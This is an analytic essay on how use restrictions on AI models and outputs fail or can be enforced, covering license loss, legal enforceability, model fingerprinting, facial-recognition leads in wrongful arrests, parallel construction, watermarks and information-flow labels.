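Permissive labels evidently survive better than the license documents behind them. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, whose other work found that the labels survive well, looked for the license texts in a follow-up, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026). They traced 124,278 chains from dataset to model to application and audited the 28,724 in which all three had one of three common permissive licenses. Of the models in those chains, 95.8% lacked the full license text. When a model did have the proper text and notice, only 5.75% of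 applications kept the notice.

These licenses require little more than copying a text file, so developers seem unlikely to comply more often with a list of forbidden uses. On GitHub, however, 74.2% of the applications had complete documents for their own license, compared with 3.2% of the models on Hugging Face, where a license is often just a label in the model's description. Hugging Face could probably raise its share by automatically adding the license text when someone chooses a label.

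Restrictions can also disappear when developers derive one model from another. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, which covers about two million models, ranks licenses by how often they appear earlier in a family of derived models. Seven of the top eight are commercial or otherwise restrictive, mostly varieties of the Gemma, Llama and OpenRAIL licenses. Models derived from those under these licenses tend to have looser licenses. The study attributes this to developers feeling more pressure to be open than fear of legal enforcement.

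### Whether the licenses can be enforced

That lack of fear may be justified. Henderson and Lemley, who teach computer science and law, argue that most of these restrictions would be hard to enforce in a US court. As of late 2024, they knew of no developer that had sued over a responsible-use term, even though there were obvious people to sue, such as those who used image generators to make sexual pictures of others without consent.

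They argue first that copying a model's answers into a training set probably doesn't infringe the developer's copyright. US copyright protects only human authorship, and the Copyright Office compares prompting a model to giving instructions to a commissioned artist. The developer contributes even less to a particular answer than the user does, and many developers assign any rights in it to the user anyway.

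The next premise, that copyright probably doesn't protect weights either, is more open to dispute. Weights come from an automated process in which nobody chooses the individual numbers, and copyright excludes functional things such as methods of operation. The obvious objection is that copyright protects compiled software even though people can't read it. Henderson and Lemley reply that compiled software is a translation of code that a person wrote, and weights are not. A developer can own the copyright in the program that runs the model, but users can run the weights with another program.

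No court has settled whether copyright protects a trained model. Jewitt and colleagues treat the conditions in model licenses as enforceable copyright conditions, but they rely on cases about ordinary software and so assume that copyright protects models too. A better argument for protection is that a developer's staff make creative choices when they select training data and shape a model's character. This argument may grow stronger as companies design their models' personalities more deliberately, but the developer would still have to show that those choices, rather than the training process, produced what someone copied.

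Without copyright, a model's license is at most a contract, and there may not be a contract at all. Meta's official download page requires people to accept its terms, but anyone can post a copy elsewhere without that requirement. Federal copyright law can also preempt, or override, a contract claim that is equivalent to a copyright claim. Appeals courts are divided on preemption. The Seventh Circuit enforced a software license in 1996 because it considered a simple two-party contract not equivalent to copyright. In 2022 the Second Circuit held that copyright law preempted a claim that Google had breached the lyrics site Genius's terms by copying its transcriptions.

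Bans on training competing models are the most vulnerable to preemption by copyright law, because they restrict copying. A ban on a harmful use, such as impersonating people, is more likely to survive because it protects something other than the right to copy. Henderson and Lemley concede that some of these bans could survive against a user who actually agreed to them.

Whether a model's use restrictions apply to someone who never accepted them depends on whether copyright protects the model's weights. Suppose a contractor accepts Meta's terms, fine-tunes Llama and posts the result without those terms, and an agency downloads it. Meta could sue the contractor, but the agency never agreed to anything. If copyright protected the weights, however, the agency would need permission to copy them, and the restrictions could apply to it too.

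Copyright would still be of limited use against a federal agency. By statute, a copyright owner whose work the US government infringes can generally sue only for money, in the Court of Federal Claims, so Meta could not get an order to stop the agency from using the model.

*Shadow Derivatives* accepts that copyright does not cover weights but argues that vendors have obtained property-like control through contracts. They sell access to a service, define the customer's output narrowly, reserve all other rights and forbid customers to extract the model or train competitors on it. The argument works for models that stay on the vendor's servers, where a stranger has no weights to copy, but it doesn't help Meta, which gives its weights away.

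People may also obey terms that a court would not enforce. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, worry that suppliers will settle open questions, such as who owns a model's outputs, through fine print they can change at any time. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) advises that, for many businesses, the license is the first legal issue to consider with a downloadable model. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, says in TechTarget's *A legal minefield* that unfamiliar, restrictive and unclear licenses create legal risk that real open-source licenses do not. A contractor with something to lose will probably avoid that risk, but an anonymous uploader, or an agency that expects no lawsuit, has less reason to.

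Henderson and Lemley would rather legislatures ban harmful uses directly than leave the matter to companies' terms, which nobody voted for. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) is less critical and argues that RAIL licenses are useful for expressing commitments but need broader oversight alongside them. A statute would have the advantage of binding people who never agreed to a developer's terms, but it would not help a developer that wants to forbid something the government regards as lawful, as in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

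### Models made for the government

A developer can also make a model refuse fewer requests for a particular customer. A contract document in The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* lists the testing and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models" among OpenAI's deliverables. It defines them as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates".

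OpenAI and the Pentagon say this was a draft released by mistake. OpenAI says the department proposed the wording, the company rejected it, and the signed agreement doesn't contain it. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase isn't in any active contract with the company.

But the government has changed its account of whether the document is final. The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, told the outlet hours later to disregard that, and said days later that it was not final. A separate page, signed by both sides on February 6, 2026, indicates that OpenAI accepted a contract version with the same number, P00003. The version signed on February 27 has the same heading about mission models, but the government redacted all the text beneath it.

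OpenAI's denial is specific, and drafts and final versions of a contract amendment can easily share a number. In its denial, OpenAI also confirmed that the Pentagon asked for such models. The denial doesn't show how often the models in use refuse, because a developer can train a model to refuse less without a contract requiring it.

It is also unclear what "minimal" meant. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, thinks it likely referred to "little or no safeguards". It could also have meant fewer mistaken refusals, like those that hindered the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention when it used Anthropic's commercial model. The two are hard to separate in practice, because a model that discusses airstrikes with an authorized planner will probably discuss them with other users too.

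If OpenAI agreed to supply such a model, that would be a partial repeal of its limits rather than erosion, because OpenAI itself would have made the change. But an integrator that had tested only the public version of ChatGPT could easily overestimate how much the government version would refuse. The Intercept found that all four of the Pentagon's 2025 prototype agreements provided for "iterative refinement" of the companies' models, so government versions may keep diverging from public ones.

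Who owns a customized model affects where it can be used next. Under vendors' usual terms, improvements belong to the vendor even if they came from a customer's data, according to *Shadow Derivatives*. By contrast, the General Services Administration's March and June 2026 drafts both gave the government the outputs, and the June draft also barred suppliers from training on government data. Those terms suggest the agency would control a model customized with its records, though the supplier would still have a claim to the underlying model.

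If the agency owned the customized version, it could presumably give it to a second agency that had never accepted the developer's terms. If the supplier kept ownership and licensed the model to one agency, the supplier could require its own consent for any transfer. A developer that wants its use limits to hold should therefore negotiate over transfers of customized models as well as ownership of its original weights.

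### Deleting models and limiting their purpose

Deleting data does not undo what a model has learned from it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, has therefore required some companies to delete models as well as data. The FTC alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had misled users about face recognition and used their photos to develop the technology. A 2021 settlement required Everalbum to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with those photos. The next year, the company formerly known as Weight Watchers agreed to delete algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents' consent.

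This remedy is tougher than deleting data, because it takes away what the company gained. But it depends on someone knowing which models used the data. An FTC order also binds the company that signed it, not a customer who already has a copy of the model. The agency's 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid went further by requiring the company to delete images from its face recognition system and algorithms developed from them, and to direct third parties to do the same. A third party that ignored the request would not have broken the order unless it was acting for Rite Aid.

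The FTC does not police federal agencies, so if ICE trained a model on improperly shared Medicaid records, the states would have to ask a court to order ICE to delete the model. Judge Talwani's order about tax data might cover a model trained on that data, because it barred ICE from relying on the information as well as viewing or copying it.

The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier want the law to act before any such misuse. They argue that purpose limitation in European law does not cover trained models, particularly when developers anonymize the training data first. A model trained for medical research could help an insurer set premiums or an employer screen applicants. Patients' data would then serve a purpose they never agreed to, even if nobody disclosed their records. Their proposal would require whoever trains a model to define its purpose and would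 bar anyone from using it for another.

The proposal would suit narrow models well. Suppose a health agency trained a model on Medicaid claims to detect fraud, then offered it to ICE to help find people. The agency could truthfully tell ICE that it was sharing no records, but the new purpose would be just as incompatible as if it had shared them. The proposal fits general-purpose models less well. A broad stated purpose, such as "assisting users", would rule out almost nothing, while a narrow one would forbid most of what people want the models for. Strict limits might also stop useful research that nobody foresaw when training began.

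### Testing a model's ancestry

An originator can enforce a license on derived models only if it can recognize them. McDuff and colleagues, who support behavioral-use licenses, call the tools for tracking compliance "severely lacking". Scanning software can find a licensed model in someone's code, but it can't determine what the person does with the model. Tests of whether one model was derived from another have improved since, but they can't determine how a model is used either.

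The most reliable tests of whether two models are related compare their weights. In 2025 Sally Zhu and colleagues published a test of whether two models began training from independent random starting points. They applied it to all 210 pairs among 21 downloadable models and correctly identified every related pair, even after extensive fine-tuning. A second version can match parts of models that have been rearranged and detect a relationship even when individual layers have been retrained from scratch.

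Such a test needs both sets of weights, which a company or an agency may refuse to hand over. In 2025, Ivica Nikolić and colleagues instead compared the answers of more than 600 models. They found 80% to 90% of the derived models, and 90% to 95% of the models they identified as derived were correctly identified. That is accurate enough to start an inquiry, but risky as the only evidence in a lawsuit.

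The false positive rate also matters more in a large search. Suppose a test finds 85% of derived models and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If a developer checks 10,000 models, of which 100 derive from its own, the test will correctly flag 85 and wrongly flag 99. More than half the accusations would be false. The developer would do better to use the test to pick out suspect models and then ask for their weights.

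Developers can make copies of a model easier to recognize by fingerprinting it, which means training it before release to give unusual answers to certain secret questions. They can then put those questions to a suspected copy. In 2025, Anshul Nasery and colleagues put 24,576 fingerprints into a version of Llama without making it noticeably worse, and the fingerprints persisted after ordinary fine-tuning. Later that year, Nasery and others tested ten recent fingerprinting schemes against a host who was trying to avoid detection, and defeated all ten while keeping the model useful. Fingerprints therefore seem better at catching careless copying than deliberate theft.

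Tests that compare weights can miss distillation, because a model trained from scratch on another model's answers starts from independent weights. Such a test could correctly find the weights unrelated even if one model got most of its knowledge from the other. The original model's developer would then have to look for traces of its model in the newer model's answers, and for evidence of who collected the answers used in training. If the newer model runs on a classified government network, the developer would first need permission to query it.

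## AI outputs reused as leads, evidence and data

Researchers can test whether one model was derived from another, but an address copied from a tax return into a case file looks the same as an address from any other source. Even an officer who knew the address's full history might be unsure whether it counts as derived from the tax return.

### Three senses of "derived from"

An output may derive from a restricted source because it repeats the source's content, verbatim or paraphrased. It may also derive from the source because nobody would have produced the output without it, or because a record, such as a log or a citation, links the two.

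Suppose an analyst asks a model to summarize five records about a man: his driver's license, a pay record, a court record, a police report and a tax record. Only the tax record is restricted. The software stores the sources the model cites for each sentence of the summary.

| Sentence in the summary | Where it came from | Repeats the tax record? | Depends on it causally? | Does a citation link them? |
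|---|---|---|---|---|
| He lives at 12 Elm Street | The license and the tax record both contain the address, and the model cites the license | Yes | No | No |
| He works nights | The pay record, which the analyst requested only because the tax record named the employer | No | Yes | No |
| He has no convictions | The court record, though the model cites all five records | No | No | Yes |

A ban on repeating the tax record would cover the address, even though the analyst could have taken it from the license. A causal rule would cover the night shifts, even though the tax record doesn't mention them. A rule based on citations would cover neither, but it would restrict the sentence about convictions, which has nothing to do with the man's taxes.

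In the intelligence agencies, derivative classification depends mainly on whether a new product repeats classified content. Courts mainly consider whether the original material led to the new evidence, and software can trace only the links that somebody recorded. An output can therefore lose its restriction just by moving to an institution that defines "derived" differently.

### From investigative lead to warrant

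Police face recognition software compares a picture of an unknown person with a database and returns a list of candidates, ranked by similarity. The right person may not be on the list. Agencies therefore often mark the results as investigative leads, which officers may use to decide whom to investigate but may not treat as proof of identity.

In February 2024, Cleveland detectives had video of a man shooting another man in the street and then running toward an apartment building. Six days later, they saw someone near the building whose build, hairstyle, clothing and walk were like the shooter's. They sent pictures of him to a fusion center, which searched for his face with Clearview AI. Judge Calabrese (2025), in *State v. Tolbert*, quotes the disclaimer on the results that investigators were to verify any identification independently.

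The face recognition search returned at least eight candidate photos, according to the *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). The fusion center's email called Qeyeon Tolbert a "likely match". In his search warrant application, the detective wrote that police had "received an identification" from the center. He did not mention face recognition, the other candidates or the disclaimer. The judge signed the warrant, and police found a gun in Tolbert's apartment and arrested him.

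The detective acknowledged receiving the disclaimer, but the restriction did not reach the judge. The disclaimer's wording may have contributed, because it also prohibited sharing the results outside the agency or using them in "any court filing". A detective who followed it literally could not have told the judge about the search. The prosecution argues that a warrant application is not a court filing in that sense. A lead-only marking would be safer if it required officers to disclose the search to the judge.

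A police spokesperson told The Record that the fusion center, not the police, had decided to use face recognition.

### What a photo lineup adds

A photo lineup can make a lead look like independent evidence. After two men beat a security guard on a train platform near St. Louis, a detective used facial recognition to search more than 250,000 mug shots for a match to a blurry face partly hidden by a hood and a mask. The local policy called such results "nonscientific" and warned against relying on them alone. The detective put one of the candidates, Christopher Gatlin, in a lineup.

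The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) describes what happened next. The guard had a brain injury and remembered almost nothing. He discarded Gatlin's photo and pointed to another man, but a second detective kept prompting him until he chose Gatlin. Police had no other evidence when they filed a complaint, which stated only that Gatlin "has been identified". Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on release. A judge later threw out the identification, and prosecutors dropped the case.

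Even a properly run lineup would have been weak evidence. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitnesses, told the Post that the software may pick someone who looks so much like the culprit that most witnesses could not tell them apart. As an invented example, suppose a match is right half the time, and a witness picks the real culprit from a lineup 60% of the time. If the witness would pick an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time, a positive identification raises the probability of guilt from 50% to 86%. If the witness would pick an innocent lookalike 40% of the time, the probability rises only to 60%. The identification adds less in the second case because the witness is relying on the same resemblance that the software used to find the suspect.

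### How often police ignored the marking

The Post identified 75 police departments that used face recognition. Forty shared records of cases in which it had led to arrests, and 23 of those departments gave enough detail to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Fifteen of the 23, in 12 states, had arrested people without any independent evidence, in most cases against their own policies.

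Nearly two-thirds is the share of departments that made at least one such arrest, not the share of arrests. Departments that keep detailed records may also be atypical. Still, the finding shows that officers in many places treated a lead as an identification. Some put this in writing, including in one police report that called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

The Post knew of eight wrongful arrests. By April 2026 the ACLU knew of at least 14, though some of the additional cases may be older ones discovered later. Nobody knows the true number, because police seldom reveal that they used the software.

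A correct match can mislead too. Miami police arrested Jason Vernau on suspicion of cashing a fraudulent check after software correctly recognized him in a bank's video. But he had cashed a legitimate check there the same day, and the bank had sent police the wrong clip.

Photos from such arrests can also become data for later searches. Gatlin's face was in the St. Louis database because of earlier arrests, one of them on a burglary charge that prosecutors dropped. Unless someone removes the photo, a wrongful arrest can make the same person a candidate again.

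Face recognition can still help police when they properly investigate the leads it produces. Federal investigators used it to identify people at the Capitol on January 6, 2021, then gathered phone location data and social media posts. A lead-only rule allows this and forbids only acting on a match without further investigation.

### Robert Williams and the Detroit settlement

In 2018 someone stole watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft* reports that software flagged Robert Williams's driver's license photo as a likely match to the man on the store's video. A state examiner then chose Williams from hundreds of candidates. Police showed a photo lineup to a security contractor who had not witnessed the theft, only watched the video. She also chose Williams, and police arrested him in January 2020.

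He sued, arguing that a detective had misled the magistrate by leaving facts out of the warrant application. Detroit settled in June 2024 for $300,000 and new police rules. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement* (2024) records no admission of liability. Officers must now have independent evidence against a person before seeking an arrest warrant. According to the ACLU of Michigan, they also need such evidence before putting someone in a lineup because of a face recognition match. The city agreed to audit every case since 2017 in which it had used face recognition to get an arrest warrant. The court can enforce the agreement for four years.

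The lineup rule is the more important of the two, because otherwise police could use a lineup to manufacture the evidence they need for a warrant. The settlement also lets a court enforce a policy that officers could previously ignore, but it binds only Detroit. *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD* (Burt, 2026) describes an arrest in Nevada that followed a match by a casino's software. A police department's policy on searches by its own analysts might not cover such a match.

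### The 2026 lawsuits

Several recent lawsuits concern what officers left out of their accounts. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that a Florida officer seeking a warrant for a Mr. Dillon did not mention that the original image was poor or that a license-plate search suggested Dillon's vehicles had been nowhere near the scene. If that is right, police withheld the output that helped Dillon while passing on the one that pointed to him.

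A Tennessee woman named Lipps is seeking $10 million from Fargo, North Dakota, and one of its detectives after spending six months in jail, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) reports that her complaint alleges police treated a facial recognition match as probable cause, the level of suspicion the Constitution requires for an arrest, without corroborating it.

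The strongest ruling so far came on November 6, 2026, in a case from Florence, Kentucky, where the Post had already found four arrests made without independent corroboration. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that Judge S. Chad Meredith held that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also denied the detective immunity for now. The plaintiff, Alain Vizcay Osorio, had shown that he was not at the bank when someone presented the fraudulent check. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the court has not yet decided whether he is liable.

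In August 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan ruled for a Detroit detective in a similar case (*Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*). Police had arrested Porcha Woodruff for carjacking after a face match, but in her case the victim had also picked her out of a photo lineup. If courts accept such lineups as corroboration, Meredith's rule will be easy to satisfy.

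### When courts exclude derived evidence

In US criminal trials, the exclusionary rule generally keeps out evidence that police obtained by violating the defendant's constitutional rights. It also covers derived evidence, meaning evidence that police found because of the violation. If police illegally search a phone, learn from it about a storage unit and find drugs there, a court will usually exclude the drugs too.

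The rule has three main exceptions:

- **Independent source.** Police also obtained the evidence lawfully, without relying on the violation. In *Murray v. United States* (1988), agents illegally entered a warehouse, saw marijuana and then got a warrant without mentioning the entry. The Supreme Court held that the marijuana was admissible if what they saw had affected neither their decision to seek the warrant nor the judge's decision to grant it.
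- **Inevitable discovery.** Police would have found the evidence lawfully anyway. In *Nix v. Williams* (1984), a suspect led officers to a child's body after an improper interrogation, but a search party was already approaching the place.
- **Attenuation.** The connection to the violation is too weak. In *Utah v. Strieff* (2016), an officer illegally stopped a man, discovered an existing warrant for his arrest and found drugs on him. The Court held that the warrant had broken the connection.

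The exclusionary rule does little to enforce most use restrictions, because it enforces the Constitution rather than an agency's policy or a supplier's terms. In *United States v. Caceres* (1979), the Supreme Court admitted recordings that IRS agents had made in violation of the agency's own rules. Defendants can usually object only to violations of their own rights, and the rule generally does not apply in civil deportation hearings. Courts therefore do not automatically exclude evidence when a detective ignores a lead-only marking.

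The marking can still matter because of what the detective tells the judge. Under *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), a defendant can challenge a warrant if an officer deliberately or recklessly included false statements in the application. The court disregards those statements and decides whether the rest of the application establishes probable cause. In Ohio, an omission also counts if the officer meant it to mislead or was reckless about whether it would.

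In Tolbert's case, the trial court excluded the gun and other evidence in January 2025. The appeals court reversed that decision in September because the trial court had not made the findings that *Franks* requires. The trial court excluded the evidence again, and by April 2026 the case was back on appeal.

The ACLU argues that without the supposed identification, the application could not justify the search. The question is closer than the ACLU suggests in its brief, because detectives had video linking the gunman to the building. But the application's only link between the suspect and Apartment 1 was the sentence saying that the fusion center had identified a man who was on parole there. The match may have been correct, and prosecutors say they probably cannot convict Tolbert without the evidence from the search. Excluding it would protect the honesty of warrant applications but might prevent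 a conviction in a sound murder case.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act requires the government to notify defendants before using evidence "obtained or derived from" surveillance under the act against them, so that they can challenge it. The act does not define "derived", and prosecutors initially decide whether evidence qualifies. For about five years after Congress created Section 702, the program for intercepting foreigners' messages, no defendant received notice that evidence came from it. The Justice Department began giving notice in 2013, after its lawyers had assured the Supreme Court that defendants would receive it.

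Agron Hasbajrami received notice of the surveillance in his case only after he had pleaded guilty to a terrorism charge. A judge later held that the FBI's warrantless searches for his messages had violated the Constitution, but declined to exclude the evidence because the agents had acted in good faith.

### Parallel construction

Defendants can use these protections only if they learn where the evidence came from. In parallel construction, investigators obtain information from a source they want to hide, then obtain it again by ordinary means and present only the second source. For example, agents might learn from an intercepted message that a truck is carrying drugs and ask local police to find a reason to stop it. The police stop the truck for a broken taillight and leave the message out of their report.

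The drugs were still found because of the intercept, so under *Murray* the traffic stop would not be an independent source. But the court doesn't know about the intercept and has no reason to ask about it. The notice requirement also fails if prosecutors treat the drugs as derived only from the stop, or don't know about the intercept.

Human Rights Watch's *US Secret Evidence Erodes Fair Trial Rights* (2018) concluded that US authorities deliberately conceal the origins of evidence and may do so regularly. This concealment makes the practice hard to count. The best official evidence is the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Use of Administrative Subpoenas* (2019), which examined the agency's use of bulk data. Investigators who received information from such a program were told to keep it out of court papers and separate from official files.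 They could obtain it again, for instance by issuing a new subpoena for the case.

The government argues that revealing a sensitive program would alert the people it targets. Courts have long let police protect informants for a similar reason. The evidence that reaches the jury also comes from a real stop or subpoena, so the jury isn't hearing anything false. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General accepted part of this argument, finding "nothing inherently inappropriate" in the technique, provided that prosecutors met their duties to disclose evidence to the defense.

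That condition is hard to reconcile with the instructions. A prosecutor who reviews the official file cannot disclose what agents have deliberately kept out of it. The defense of the practice would be much stronger if agents always told the prosecutor about the original source and a judge could examine it in private. That would keep the program secret from its targets while letting someone outside the agency decide whether the second source was independent.

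Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* argues that undisclosed AI identifications have the same effect. By the time the defense sees the file, the case may rest on a confession or a vehicle that police found after the identification. The term "parallel construction" is a stretch when officers merely write that they "identified" someone, because they have not invented a second route to the suspect, but the defendant is in much the same position. The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) examined records from more than 1,000 investigations in 15 states and found that authorities routinely did not tell defendants about the software.

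### AI-written reports and copied scores

Readers can fail to recognize AI-generated text even when no one meant to hide its origin. In November 2025 a federal judge criticized immigration agents for using AI to write reports on their use of force (Associated Press' *Judge warns of AI-written immigration use-of-force reports* (2025)). One body-camera video showed an agent giving ChatGPT a short description and several images and asking for a narrative. A reader would take the report for the agent's own recollection, though the model may have filled gaps with what usually happens in such encounters.

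Draft One, made by the police equipment company Axon, drafts reports from body-camera audio. EFF found in 2025 that the tool did not keep the original draft, so nobody could compare the model's words with the officer's. California passed a law that year requiring police to disclose when they used AI to write a report, keep the first draft as long as the final version, and record who used the tool and which recordings it drew on. These rules keep a report linked to its sources, but someone who copies a paragraph into another file can still omit the disclosure.

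Scores are even easier to misread when someone copies them. An 80 might mean that a person is 80% likely to live at an address, or that the person ranks above 80% of others. The Wisconsin Supreme Court addressed this problem in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Corrections officials used a program called COMPAS to estimate a person's risk of reoffending and plan treatment and supervision, but sentencing judges also received its scores in reports. The court let judges consider the scores, but not to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required the reports to include written warnings about the program's limitations, so the warnings are at least in the same document as the score, though a judge may ignore them.

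### Provenance metadata and watermarks

Provenance metadata records who made a file, what tool they used and how it was edited. Content Credentials, the leading standard, adds a digital signature that reveals tampering. The metadata can hold detailed conditions on use, but it is attached to the file, so a screenshot or a pasted paragraph normally doesn't include it.

In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight social media platforms. Only YouTube gave viewers any indication that it was not real, and it put the notice in the video's description. The test measured only what viewers saw, so some platforms may have read the metadata without displaying it. Either way, the next reader would not see a use restriction stored in that metadata.

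A watermark is a hidden pattern in the content itself. To watermark text, a model slightly favors certain words as it writes, and a detector checks whether those words appear more often than they would by chance. The pattern survives copying and pasting, but paraphrasing weakens it. In 2023 John Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that after people had heavily paraphrased watermarked text, a detector needed an average of 800 tokens, or roughly 600 words, to recognize it. They had set the detector to mistakenly flag only one unmarked text in 100,000.

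Detection needs a long text because the score grows with the square root of the text's length. Suppose chance alone would put half of all tokens on the favored list. A text of T tokens, with a share s on the list, then scores z = 2(s − 0.5)√T standard deviations above chance. If paraphrasing has reduced s to 57.5%, an 800-token text scores 4.2, which is convincing. An 80-token case note scores 1.3, and about one in eleven unmarked notes would score at least that high.

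Watermarks are also a poor fit for police and intelligence summaries in other ways. According to Google's guidance, its SynthID text watermark works less well on factual answers, where the model has little freedom to choose its words, and rewriting or translation can greatly weaken it. Image watermarks can survive ordinary cropping and compression better, but not always a determined attack. In 2025, Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner's UnMarker attack reduced the detection rate of the most resistant scheme they tested to 43%.

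Even if a watermark survives, it usually shows only that an AI system made the content. A judge would not learn from it that a match was one of several candidates, nor would an immigration officer learn that an address came from a restricted file.

### What an output needs to carry

A condition is safest in the sentence that people will copy. The Cleveland detective could have written that a face recognition search of a store's video returned several people, that an analyst considered Tolbert a likely match, and how detectives then checked the match. Another officer could still shorten this to "police identified Tolbert", but would have to delete the qualifications deliberately, and that deliberate deletion would make a challenge under *Franks* easier.

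The output also needs a reference to the original result, so that a judge or defense lawyer can see the other candidates and the quality of the image. For a summary of several records, the reference should connect each sentence to the records it draws on. Listing all the records under every sentence would restrict harmless facts and lead readers to ignore the warning. The condition should also include whom to contact about a new use, as O'Connor recommended for caveats.

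None of this works for the night shifts in the five-record summary unless the analyst records why she requested the pay record, because no software could discover that reason by examining the finished sentence. If she acts on the tax record without writing anything down, or agents deliberately hide a source, the only evidence may be the log of who opened the restricted record. A court would need access to that log and a reason to look at it.

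## Technical controls that travel with data or stay with the supplier

A condition written into a report works only if the next reader obeys it. Software can enforce some conditions without relying on the reader, mainly in two ways. An originator can lock data together with its conditions and send both out, or it can keep the data or the model on its own servers, answer requests, and stop answering when a customer breaks the rules.

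### Data locked to its conditions

A sticky policy is a machine-readable list of conditions attached to data. In strong versions, the originator encrypts the data, and nobody gets the key without accepting the conditions. Pearson and Casassa Mont (2021), in *Sticky Policies*, give the example of a hospital record that goes to a research institution. The patient wants only research teams to see it, wants them to delete it after three years, and wants a notice whenever someone passes it on. Their scheme has five steps:

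1. The patient's software encrypts the record with a new key.
2. It combines the key with a short code computed from the policy's text, and encrypts both so that only a trust authority, an independent body the patient has chosen, can open them.
3. The recipient gets the locked record and the locked key, and asks the trust authority to release the key.
4. The trust authority checks the recipient against the policy. It may demand a signed promise, consult a blacklist or test the recipient's computer.
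5. If the recipient passes, the trust authority logs the promise and sends the key.

The code in the second step prevents a recipient from substituting a looser policy. If the institution forwards the locked record, the next recipient must also apply to the trust authority to read it. A flow-down clause fails when one company forgets to copy it into the next contract, but the record stays locked even if a company forgets to pass on the restrictions.

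Industry has adopted the policies more readily than the encryption. The International Data Spaces Association's *Enhancing data protection with usage control* describes standard templates for conditions such as "only for research" or "use and then delete".

The trust authority is a weak point, since anyone who corrupts it can open everything. In *Beyond Centralized Policy Decision Points*, Nazir, Rehmani and colleagues (2026) replaced it with several independent servers that each evaluate a request, and released data only if a majority agreed, so an attacker would have to corrupt three servers out of five. Their system handled all 9,000 requests in a performance test based on hospital data, but it slowed as the number of servers and simultaneous requests grew. When too few servers were reachable, it refused every request. This keeps the data secret but could endanger a patient whose doctor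 needs a record in an emergency.

Adding servers does not help after the fifth step because, as Pearson and Casassa Mont acknowledge, decryption breaks the link between the data and its policy. A research team that promised to delete the record in three years can then keep it.

### Originator control in software

Park and Sandhu (2002), in *Originator Control in Usage Control*, proposed software that would enforce originator control even after the recipient opens a file. In their design, a file opens only inside a trusted viewer, which can disable printing and saving. The viewer needs a license signed by the originator or someone the originator has authorized.

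The originator can answer every license request itself, or give a recipient a "license-granting ticket" to approve others on its behalf. A ticket can expire after a set time or number of uses. In the Arar case, the Canadian police could have licensed the FBI to read their files without giving it a ticket. US immigration officials would then have needed a license from Canada, even if no one had attached a caveat.

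The FBI would first have had to install the viewer, and the Canadians would have had to trust it on the FBI's computers. Park and Sandhu concede that it is hard to build software that stays trustworthy when the machine's owner wants to defeat it.

### Labels that combine

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and carries them to everything computed from it. According to *CamFlow* (2015), these labels are simple enough to check continuously, whereas sticky policies are more complex, so systems tend to enforce them only at certain points, such as when data moves between organizations.

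Suppose record A shows where a car has been and is labeled "California only", while record B contains a patient's address and is labeled "no immigration use". An analyst's software combines them into a profile, which automatically gets both labels. Only agencies that both labels allow may receive the profile, and nobody may use it for a purpose that either label forbids.

| Request for the profile | "California only" | "No immigration use" | Result |
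|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland police, for a burglary case | Pass | Pass | Released |
| Oregon State Police, for a burglary case | Fail | Pass | Blocked |
| A California sheriff, to help ICE find someone | Pass | Fail | Blocked |
| ICE, for a deportation case | Fail | Fail | Blocked |

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives a general rule for labels that list authorized readers. Only people authorized to read every source document may read anything made from them. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a product of both. Combining documents can therefore shrink the list of authorized readers but not expand it.

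Removing a label is called declassification, and only a named authority may do it. In this example, the analyst could not lift either restriction. The city that owns record A could lift "California only" so that Oregon's police could use the profile in a murder case, but the ban on immigration use would remain because only the health agency that owns record B could lift it.

The agency label is more reliable than the purpose label. Software can verify that an account belongs to the Oregon State Police, but a California sheriff who is helping ICE can type "burglary" and get the profile. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) proposes giving an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks, a short-lived certificate for actions that fit the user's current request. That certificate also cannot prove that later use of the data will fit the same purpose.

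### When labels accumulate

Labels spread easily and rarely come off, a problem researchers call label creep. If a case file draws on 20 records, and each has a one-in-ten chance of carrying a restriction, the file has an 88% chance of carrying at least one. An agency that labeled everything faithfully might soon be unable to share most of its work.

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, measured label creep in simulated teams of AI agents. Some steps in each task introduced data labeled as sensitive, and any agent that received it kept the label permanently. They calculated the share of steps that either introduced sensitive data or were performed by an agent carrying the label.

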